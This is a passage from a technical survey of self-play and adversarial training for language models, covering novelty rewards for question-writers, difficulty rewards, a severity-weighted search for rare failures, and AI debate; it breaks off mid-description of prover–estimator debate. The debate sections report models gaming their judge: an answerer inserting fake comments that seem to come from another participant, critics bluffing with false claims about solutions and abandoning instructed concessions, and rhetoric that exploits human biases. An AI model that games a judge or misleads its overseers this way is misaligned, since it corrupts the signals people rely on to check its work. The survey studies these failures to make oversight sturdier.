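Mishra ran Prism and R-Zero for four rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The effective number of clusters, calculated from the reported entropies, was 31 for the untrained model, 13 for R-Zero and 56 for Prism. R-Zero's largest cluster held 951 questions, almost all of them about when one polynomial divides another. Some of Prism's improvement on this measure is expected, because Mishra measured coverage with the same encoder and clusters that the reward used.

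Prism's solver beat R-Zero's on all seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging 52.5 against 49.9. The evidence for what caused the improvement is weaker. On MATH-500, the coverage reward alone raised the score from 79.6 to 80.5, a gain smaller than the sampling error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question test. Prism also restarts the question-writer from the latest solver each round, which on its own lowered the score slightly. The two changes together raised it to 81.0.

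*OCNR*, which Seungyoo Lee and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rewards the writer more for questions that look unfamiliar, and it does so without a map. It trains a one-class detector, a model that learns what one category looks like so that it can recognise anything outside it. Here the category is questions the solver has already trained on. As Li, Huang and colleagues describe it, the detector learns a single centre in the solver's internal representation of questions and measures distance from that centre.

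Measuring novelty with the solver's own representation makes sense, since a question is useful if it is new to the solver. But the measure then shifts as the solver learns. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which uses a related method to reward unusual answers, avoids this by measuring novelty against a frozen model. A single centre may also be too crude, because if past questions form two distant groups, the centre could lie between them, where the writer has never tried a question.

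Lee and colleagues report that OCNR lets models keep improving for many more rounds on mathematics and coding. Li, Huang and colleagues compared the best rounds of OCNR and R-Zero. On Qwen3-4B-Base, OCNR scored 49.6 and R-Zero 49.1; on a 3B Llama model, OCNR scored 28.1 and R-Zero 28.3. These figures suggest that OCNR adds little to peak performance, but they don't test whether it keeps models improving for longer, because best-round scores don't show any later decline.

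### Rewarding novelty without rewarding nonsense

Rewarding novelty can favor strange questions over useful ones, because strange questions may be the easiest unfamiliar ones to write. Suppose developers add a novelty score between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.3, to a difficulty reward that can reach 0.5. A bizarre question that the solver always answers in the same way has a difficulty reward of 0 and a novelty score of 1, so it gets a total reward of 0.30. A useful question with a difficulty reward of 0.25 and a novelty score of 0.1 gets only 0.28.

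Multiplying the two terms, as Prism does, reduces the bizarre question's reward to zero. *ExTra* (2026) follows the same principle when it rewards unusual solutions, paying the bonus only if the solution is correct. For question-writers, multiplying by difficulty isn't enough if difficulty depends on agreement among the solver's answers, because an ambiguous question can split the answers too. The reward needs a validity term as well:

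validity × difficulty × novelty

Li, Huang and colleagues' method is close to this. A question that passes the solver's validity vote earns its difficulty reward only if it also passes a novelty check. For that check, a frozen copy of the untrained model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If a share p of the batch tests the same task, the chance of passing is roughly

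(1 − p)⁸

which is 43% for a task that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%. For a batch of 2,048 questions, this takes about 16,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 2.1 million. By round five, the five most common tasks made up 24% of the questions, compared with 69% under R-Zero.

More variety was not always better. Doubling the number of comparisons to sixteen spread the questions further but lowered the solver's mathematics scores, perhaps because the check also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises. When Mishra raised the weight on rare clusters from 5 to 8, the MATH-500 score also fell, from 81.0 to 78.8. Mishra attributes the drop to the writer targeting obscure clusters at the expense of question quality, but a weight of 1 produced an even lower score, and chance could account for part of the pattern.

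Validity also seems to matter more than novelty over long runs. When Li, Huang and colleagues removed the validity feedback, performance collapsed late in a ten-round run. When they removed the novelty feedback instead, performance declined only mildly and stayed above that of the untrained model.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it constrains | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
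| Vocabulary dropout | Sampling | Very little computation | Too much blocking hurts small models |
| Random comparisons (Li, Huang and colleagues) | Reward, within a batch | Eight model judgments per question | No memory of earlier rounds |
| MAP with SAM | Reward, using past questions | A 7B model writes a program for each question | Needs solutions that resemble programs |
| Topic counts (Mishra) | Reward, using past topic counts | 1.7% more time per round | Cannot reward topics missing from the map |
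| OCNR | Reward, using a detector of past questions | Twice as many candidate questions | The measure shifts as the solver learns |
| Several probers or answerers | Population | Memory and computation for each extra model | All may share the same blind spot |

Unlike the novelty rewards, vocabulary dropout doesn't reward the prober for unusual questions, so it doesn't encourage irrelevant ones. But it doesn't track what the prober has already asked, so it could be combined with topic counts or MAP, which do. Using several answerers would also help, because a trick that works against one may fail against the others, as OpenAI found with GPT-Red.

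A prober whose job is to find mistakes shouldn't cover every topic evenly. If a third of its probes test leap days and the answerer has mastered them, those probes are largely wasted, apart from the few needed to catch forgetting. Developers can get a more useful figure by computing the effective number only over valid probes that the answerer got wrong, grouped by the skill that failed. In the ten-probe example, if the answerer missed four percentage questions and no leap-day questions, that number would be 1. This could mean either that the answerer had no other weaknesses or that the prober had stopped testing other skills, so developers would still need to test the answerer with probes from another source.

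## Keeping the probes at a useful difficulty

The answerer learns nothing from the prober's questions, even if they are valid and varied, when it gets all of them right or all of them wrong. This disengagement wastes compute in any training method. In GRPO, which many of the recent language-model experiments use, it removes the training signal completely.

### When every attempt scores alike

GRPO samples a group of answers to one probe and gives each answer the signal

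(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each right answer then gets a signal of +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero.

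With a pass rate of p and independent attempts, the chance that all eight score alike is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Chance of no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

The chances are the same for correspondingly low pass rates, so a pass rate of 0.1 also gives 43%. Doubling the attempts to sixteen only lowers the 92% to 85%.

Probes that the answerer has mastered can also harm training. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of right answers, about 8% of the groups on mastered probes contain such a mistake. A single rejected answer in a group gets a large signal of −2.65, so training pushes hard against a right answer. When the rewards carry no signal, a KL penalty still pulls the answerer back towards the reference model.

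### Three ways to reward difficulty

The table compares three rewards for the prober: the failure rate 1 − p, the product p(1 − p), and R-Zero's reward, which peaks at a pass rate of one half.

| Probe | Pass rate | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Peak at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very hard | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Answer key set by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
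| Nearly mastered | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward for one attempt. It weakens the answerer's gradient when the answerer gets a probe right almost every time, just as it weakened the prober's gradient once nearly all its probes were of one kind. R-Zero's reward has a sharper peak but favours much the same probes.

The failure-rate reward is highest for impossible probes. The other two rewards are zero for those, but reach their maximum for questions about the outcome of a coin toss. Training can't change the pass rate on such questions, so their reward stays at the maximum, whereas the reward for a half-learned question falls as the answerer improves. A prober trained with either of these rewards will therefore shift towards questions with random answers unless a gate excludes them.

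The failure rate is still the better reward for finding faults, if a gate removes invalid probes. A valid question that the answerer always gets wrong is the clearest fault a prober can report, and the other two rewards give it zero. People can investigate the fault or write a correct answer for the model to imitate. But reinforcement learning from the answerer's own attempts can't use the question, because none of the attempts succeeded.

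### Rewarding a prober that sometimes loses

Researchers who evolve competing populations studied disengagement long before these language-model experiments. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) describe how both populations drift at random once one side wins every contest, because all members of a population then score the same and selection cannot favor any of them. Their remedy, reduced virulence, takes its name from biology, where a parasite that disables its host too quickly may spread less.

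They divide each prober's win rate by the highest win rate in its generation, call the result x, and set

fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Fitness is highest at x = λ. With λ = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. With λ = 0.75, the fittest prober wins three quarters as often as the most successful one. With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as p(1 − p), and the most successful prober has a fitness of zero.

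Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with populations of 25 probers and 25 answerers, each a string of 100 bits that started as all zeros. Each string played five opponents per generation, and the string with more ones won. The probers had an advantage because a mutated bit became a one 75% of the time in a prober and 50% of the time in an answerer. In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations, and the probers drifted towards 75 ones and the answerers towards 50, the levels that mutation alone produces. With λ = 0.75, the populations stayed engaged throughout.

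A less aggressive prober also drives less improvement in the answerer. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) measured this effect in a version of the game where a single population played against itself and so stayed engaged. The population reached 99.1% ones with λ = 1, 94.8% with λ = 0.75 and 75.1% with λ = 0.5. Developers would therefore want λ to be as high as possible without losing engagement. The right value changes during a run, and *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) describes a method that keeps adjusting it automatically.

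Lowering λ after the populations had disengaged did not re-engage them, because when every prober wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all have the same fitness whatever λ is. Cartlidge also evolved answerers against fresh random opponents in every generation. These answerers reached about 60 ones, fewer than in an engaged pair but more than the 50 in a disengaged pair. This is some reason to keep a supply of probes that doesn't depend on the prober.

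### PAIRED and the gap between two students

Reduced virulence works from win rates alone, so it can't tell an impossible probe from a hard one. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 for agents in simulated environments, uses a second student to tell them apart. A teacher, which corresponds to the prober, builds a maze. Two students then try to solve it: the protagonist, which the developers want to train, and the antagonist, which serves as a comparison. The teacher's reward is

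antagonist's average score − protagonist's average score

The teacher's reward is the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, so the teacher gains from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The antagonist's success proves that those mazes are solvable. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both students fail, or a mastered one, which both solve. If both can only guess, the gap averages out to zero. The drawback is that the teacher also gets no reward for a solvable maze that is still too hard for both students.

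PAIRED often performed worse than its theory suggested. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced this to two problems. First, the teacher has to set more than 169 parameters to lay out a maze before it receives any reward, and it tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. Second, the protagonist could fall behind permanently, as it did in a car-racing task where the teacher's early tracks put it at a disadvantage. The gap between protagonist and antagonist then stayed positive even on easy tracks, so the teacher had no reason to build harder ones. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, which shows that a gap between students can indicate that a task is solvable without indicating that the weaker student is about to learn it.

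Mediratta and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out, and also trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist's actions. The table shows average solve rates on 12 unseen mazes over five seeds, after training on mazes with 25 blocks.

| Version | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With copying | 18% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
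| No teacher, selecting from random mazes | 64% |

The entropy bonus made the largest difference, and copying helped only alongside it. On a second set of mazes, the bonus worked best without copying, and it helped more than replacing the learned teacher with an evolutionary search. Selecting from random mazes still matched the best version of PAIRED within the margin of error. Developers of a question-answering model can't easily adopt that method, because random words don't form a question.

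### Regret that training cannot reduce

PAIRED's gap is an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible score on a task and the student's score. If the teacher maximises regret, the student has the lowest achievable worst-case regret at equilibrium. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stop too early at this equilibrium.

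In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the student, but one has its goal on the left and the other on the right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The student can only guess, which gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1 in each maze and training can't lower it. Its regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore ends up choosing only the T-mazes, even if the student hasn't learned to solve ordinary ones. An ambiguous question has the same structure if the prober knows the intended reading and the answerer can't.

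Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains a series of teachers:

1. Train the first teacher and the student until the regret seems to have stopped falling.
2. Save the tasks that this teacher chose.
3. Start a new teacher that may choose only tasks the student can distinguish from the saved ones.
4. Train the student on the new tasks, but leave its behaviour unchanged in any situation that could also arise in a saved task.
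5. Repeat from step 2.

If each stage reaches equilibrium, the student keeps its worst-case guarantee on the saved tasks, and its worst regret on the remaining ones cannot rise.

One test had 64 levers, one of them correct. A right choice earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, and these rewards were multiplied by 10 if the correct lever was hidden. Guessing when the lever is hidden therefore has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret when it is visible can't exceed 2. The ordinary regret-based method trained its student almost entirely on hidden levers, and the student failed even when the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi's student chose correctly every time the lever was visible and did no worse when it was hidden. In a simulated walking task with similar unknowable levels mixed in, ReMiDi raised a four-legged robot's score from −50 to 257.

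Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have regret that training can't reduce, and they acknowledge that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires knowing which situations each task can produce. Developers can't cleanly freeze a language model's behaviour on some inputs and not others, so they would have to approximate step 4, for example by continuing to train the model on saved probes.

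Some older methods instead reward learning progress, which is how much a student improves after practising a task. Impossible, random and mastered probes all score zero on this measure. But learning progress takes many attempts to estimate. At a pass rate near one half, detecting a rise of 0.1 with reasonable confidence takes about 200 attempts before practice and 200 after.

### Learnable information

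In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole data sets. They argue that self-play keeps improving a model only while the amount of structure the model can learn from its own data keeps growing. They regard a reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate as only a partial fix, because questions can get harder while repeating the same underlying structure.

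To measure learnable structure, they use epiplexity, a quantity from recent work by Finzi and colleagues. It is based on the shortest description of a data set that a learner of limited size and computing time could use. That description consists of a model of the data and a record of whatever the model fails to predict, and epiplexity is the length of the part that describes the model. Very simple data needs only a small model, and so does random data, because random data contains no pattern to describe.

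They estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up, over all tokens,

loss when the model first sees the token − loss on that token after training

For a yes-or-no answer set by a coin toss, the loss is 1 bit both before and after training, so the contribution is zero even though the pass rate is 0.5. If training lowers the loss on a learnable answer from 1 bit to 0.2, the contribution is 0.8. A large model could memorise the coin tosses and spoil the estimate, so held-out data determines when to stop.

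Liu, Qi and colleagues measured this on Absolute Zero's programming questions. The task of writing a program to fit examples contained far more learnable information than the tasks of predicting an output or finding an input. Larger solvers found more at first and then less, which Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute to memorisation. When they continued self-play over several iterations, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the questions became repetitive.

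These small experiments are consistent with the argument but don't establish the "only" in the paper's title. They include a run that failed without steady growth in learnable information, but none that succeeded because of it. Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that the measure isn't yet widely validated, and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

### When agreement no longer measures difficulty

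R-Zero's reward uses agreement among the solver's answers as a proxy for the true pass rate, and this proxy gets worse as training continues. Figures from *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues) imply that in round five, invalid questions were about 1.7 times as likely as valid ones to show the moderate agreement that R-Zero's filter selects for.

By round ten, agreement among R-Zero's answers had also stopped indicating difficulty on valid questions, because the majority answer was correct on only 2% of them. The question-writer earns its highest reward when half the answers agree, but those answers would nearly always agree on a mistake. Li, Huang and colleagues' method was still correct on 55% of its valid questions in round ten. Its difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's, so the improvement must come from its other changes, mainly the validity and novelty checks.

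The validity judge also needed to keep learning. In its best round out of five, the full method averaged 51.6 on the mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 49.9 with a frozen judge and 50.3 with no validity feedback. The difference between those last two scores may be chance, but a judge that stays the same while the questions change is evidently of little use.

### A memory of error causes

Two questions can have the same pass rate for different reasons. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes DiagEvo, a method that gives the question-writer a record of why the solver fails. After each round, a separate 4B model compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same question and finds the first step where their reasoning differs. It then describes the cause of the failure in general terms and files it under a skill.

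For example, the solver attempted the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 twice. One attempt kept a root for which the logarithms are undefined, and the other rejected it. The recorded cause of the error was a failure to check conditions after an algebraic step. A later question tested for the same failure with the equation √(x + 6) = x, where the solver had to reject the root −2.

The memory marks each cause as active or mastered. The question-writer targets active causes in proportion to how often they have led to failures, and sometimes combines one with a mastered cause from the same skill. It writes the remaining questions freely. The share of free questions is

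F₁ ÷ (F₁ + Fₜ/k)

where F₁ is the number of failures in round one, Fₜ is the number currently recorded under active causes, and k is a constant. With k = 1, half the questions are free when Fₜ equals F₁, and 80% are free when Fₜ has fallen to a quarter of F₁. A cause becomes mastered when average agreement on the questions that target it reaches 70%, and active again if new failures appear.

DiagEvo's agreement filter also requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The earlier question about a shop that lowers a price "by 20" split the answers six to four. That ratio is 1.5, so DiagEvo's filter would reject the question, whereas R-Zero's accepts it.

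With Qwen3-8B-Base as the solver, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero and 63.4 before training. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3 |
| No second filter condition | 70.9 |
| No combining of active and mastered causes | 70.8 |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1 |
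| Free questions only | 69.5 |
| Frozen question-writer | 68.5 |

The memory seems to delay the decline more than prevent it. The full method peaked in round five and fell to 71.4 by round seven, while the version with only free questions peaked in round three and fell to 68.0. Wei and colleagues chose the best checkpoint with 600 labelled questions, so they still needed outside answers to decide when to stop. They also checked majority answers against human-verified ones on 200 questions from round five. With free questions and the ordinary filter, 65% were correct. The memory raised this to 72%, and the second filter condition raised it to 75%, although a three-point difference on 200 questions could easily be chance.

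"Mastered" means only that the solver's answers agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. A solver that skips the same check every time would also reach 70% agreement, and the question-writer would then stop targeting that mistake.

### A separate search for rare failures

Keeping probes at medium difficulty steers training away from rare failures, some of which may be the most serious. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one of every 1,000 replies to a certain question. Its pass rate is 0.999, so eight attempts will reveal the failure only 0.8% of the time. Usually the prober gets no reward, R-Zero's filter discards the question, and GRPO gets no training signal. If users ask the question a million times, the model will give the dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

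The expected harm from a question is its failure rate times the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm for a puzzle and 10,000 for the dosage question, a puzzle with a failure rate of 0.5 has an expected harm of 0.5, while the dosage question, with a failure rate of 0.001, has an expected harm of 10. R-Zero's reward would be 1 for the puzzle and 0.002 for the dosage question.

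A safety programme therefore needs a second search with its own budget, in which the prober's reward is the failure rate weighted by severity. If the prober simply repeats each question, it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once, and about 30,000 for a one-in-10,000 failure. It can often find the failure in fewer attempts by looking for wordings or contexts that make it common. Ordinary training can use one that makes the model fail half the time. If the prober finds none, developers can save the dangerous reply when it appears and train against it directly, for example by pairing it with a safe reply in DPO. Checking the repair of a one-in-1,000 failure on the original question then takes about 3,000 more attempts, all without a failure.

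## Preventing either side from winning by misleading the judge

When no program can check an answer, a person or a model has to judge it. In debate, a critic helps by pointing out flaws a weaker judge would have missed. But the judge's verdict determines the rewards of both the answerer and the critic, so each can also gain by misleading the judge.

### What each side gains from a mistaken judge

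Suppose the answerer is right with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. The answerer's average reward is then

pa + (1 − p)b

and the critic gets 1 minus that amount. One common measure of judge quality is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If s is the share of all answers that the judge accepts,

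MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ (s(1 − s))]

The table starts with an answerer that is right 70% of the time and a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each later row changes one of these numbers.

| Change | Answerer's reward | Critic's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Answerer is right 80% of the time | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Judge accepts 90% of wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
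| Judge accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Judge accepts 50% of right answers | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The answerer gains 0.06 by becoming more accurate and 0.18 by making its wrong answers persuasive. The critic gains 0.06 by helping the judge catch more wrong answers and 0.28 by misleading the judge about right ones. The critic's incentive to mislead grows as the answerer becomes more accurate, because at 90% accuracy nine out of ten answers it has to attack are right.

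Real judges can be as lenient as the one in the third row. During one stretch of a training run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge accepted nearly every complete wrong answer, and even 97% of wrong answers cut off by a length limit.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

An earlier study of trained debaters, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a reading test in which they had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues instead let the answerer write its own solutions and measured whether those solutions improved.

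The answerer and critic were one model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The answerer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises its training. Both players reasoned in private, and the judge saw only their finished texts. The answerer's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. Only a comparison run used the true answers as rewards.

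| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy and judge quality fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Both held up |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. The gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate peaks higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had only one run with true rewards.

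Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when they have reached the peak. If accuracy stays near that level, they can stop training at almost any later point.

Without a critic, the answerer learned to add comments that seemed to come from another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the answerer still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the researchers did not see the same tricks late in training.

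The debate runs also learned more slowly than the runs without a critic, because they used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions. This delayed the peak and may have delayed the decline too. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show how much of the difference comes from slower learning.

Learning to persuade the judge also generalised better than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the run with true rewards overfitted badly, while what the model learned from the judge's rewards carried over better to unseen problems. They suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. Removing a few exploitable questions from the training data is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

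### Keeping the critic from winning everything

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long texts and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer texts. When the critic always wins, every solution earns the same low reward, which causes disengagement.

Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, and penalized it more the further it went over. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the answerer's accuracy held steady. A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers expect that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

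The other stabilising measure was a fourfold cut in the learning rate. Timescale theory calls for one side to learn faster than the other, but the cut did not do this. Matches between checkpoints separated by up to 5% of the run showed no clear cycling. The answerer seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%.

The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, despite these instructions, because attacking earned more reward than conceding. A critic with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. Late in training, both critics pointed out steps that the answerer had skipped, and both raised minor ambiguities in the problem's wording, which sometimes won a few of the eight votes.

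The same pressure can override bad instructions. An answerer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is a mild test, since an instruction is probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

In preliminary runs, frozen critics, which do not learn, did no better than having no critic, and neither did a version that allowed draws. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the answerer.

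### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues tested how much debate depends on the judge by preventing the judge from reasoning privately and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The restricted judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote. Without a critic, the answerer quickly exploited it. Adding a critic helped, and letting the answerer reply to the criticism helped more, bringing accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the original judge. That judge did not benefit from the reply, since the critic's text alone was enough to protect it.

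The critic mostly bluffed in front of the weak judge and made false claims about what the solution contained, and the answerer replied in increasingly forceful language. The answerer's first solutions, which its developers would use, still improved. But anyone who wanted to rely on the arguments as explanations would have good reason to distrust them.

Another experiment tested whether a critic can learn to persuade a judge of the truth. The answerer's solutions stayed fixed, and the critic's reward depended on the true answers. The critic learned fairly well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise errors, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge, whose votes may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

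### Why another team's critic exploited its judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the answerer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Both can happen because an answerer gains from being right as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If a critic lowers the acceptance of right answers from 90% to 50% and of wrong ones from 30% to 10%, being right still gives an advantage of 40 percentage points, down from 60. Methods that compare each reward with the group's average, such as GRPO, are unaffected by the overall drop in acceptance.

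Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues started with a model that had already largely mastered both solving the problems in its set and judging solutions to them. They then artificially weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with little left to learn about finding real errors can gain mainly by misleading the judge, which fits the arithmetic above.

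This can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind team's own critics also dominated when they had no word limit, on problems the model had not mastered. The word limit may therefore account for as much of the difference as the difficulty of the problems. An experiment that varied the two separately would settle this.

### Evidence from debates without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when a critic helps a judge label answers to programming and logic problems. The experiment involved no training. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the answerer defends its solution unopposed. Debate raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

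Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Developers could check both conditions before training, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, which matches DeepMind's result for its stronger judge.

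Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues summarise, imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the ones that scored best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but also selecting the critic's best outputs added little. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that frozen critics were useless. The results may differ because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas an answerer that trains for many steps can learn new ways around a critic that never changes. Both findings are preliminary, so developers should include a frozen critic as a comparison in their own runs. If it worked, they would not have to balance two learners.

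### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

DeepMind also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, but the answerer exploited this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. DeepMind had hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from accepting an incorrect one beside it. In AdvGame's experiments, by contrast, the defender was safer when the judge compared replies in pairs.

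The two judges were looking for different things. AdvGame's judge decided which reply complied better or deflected better, and it could see this in the text. Even two acceptable replies can differ in how well they deflect. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are equally wrong, yet the judge still has to reward one of them. If an answerer is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that two attempts are both right or both wrong is

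0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

In at least 58% of comparisons, the reward depends on something other than whether the answer is correct. The true share is higher, because attempts at an easy problem tend to succeed together and attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. Training on these comparisons teaches the answerer to write in the style the judge favors.

The experiments also used different training methods, and DeepMind's test of pairwise judging was preliminary. Still, developers could reduce the problem by letting the judge declare a tie, or by comparing answers in pairs only where quality is a matter of degree.

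### People and panels as judges

Human judges have biases that a debater can exploit too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style designed to exploit a bias, such as extra length or needless jargon, while the story and the opponent's text stayed the same. These styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

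The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one language model's verdict, so a randomly chosen rhetorical trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever changes verdicts, so a critic that learns over thousands of debates may well find tricks with stronger effects than these.

Debate can still help people overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single advocate did not improve it.

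Language models gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for training, where the judge will nearly always be a model because a run needs far more verdicts than people can give.

A panel of judges may be harder to mislead than a single judge, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. Carro and colleagues found that voting weighted by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly helped language models, even with up to seven members. When similar models discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A panel should therefore probably mix model families and vote before any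 discussion.

Even a few random errors by the judge may cause many more mistakes by the answerer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that learn only from the judge's verdicts and never see the true answers. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that a learner can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes on those problems. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. The worst-case problems are artificial, but they show that a judge with a 1% error rate does not guarantee an answerer with an error rate near 1%.

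Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that two cooperating debaters can learn with a constant number of mistakes but two opposed debaters can never learn. Cooperating debaters choose the arguments that reveal the most about how the judge decides, while opposed debaters choose arguments that win, which may reveal very little.

### Prover–estimator debate

A critic can also lose an argument it ought to win because it cannot find the false claim, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, but no computer may be able to find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but an honest critic who has to point to it can only guess.

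Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. Their prover gives the answer that the developers want to train. An estimator gives probabilities, and the prover also has to find mistakes in them, so it does some of the prober's work. The procedure is:

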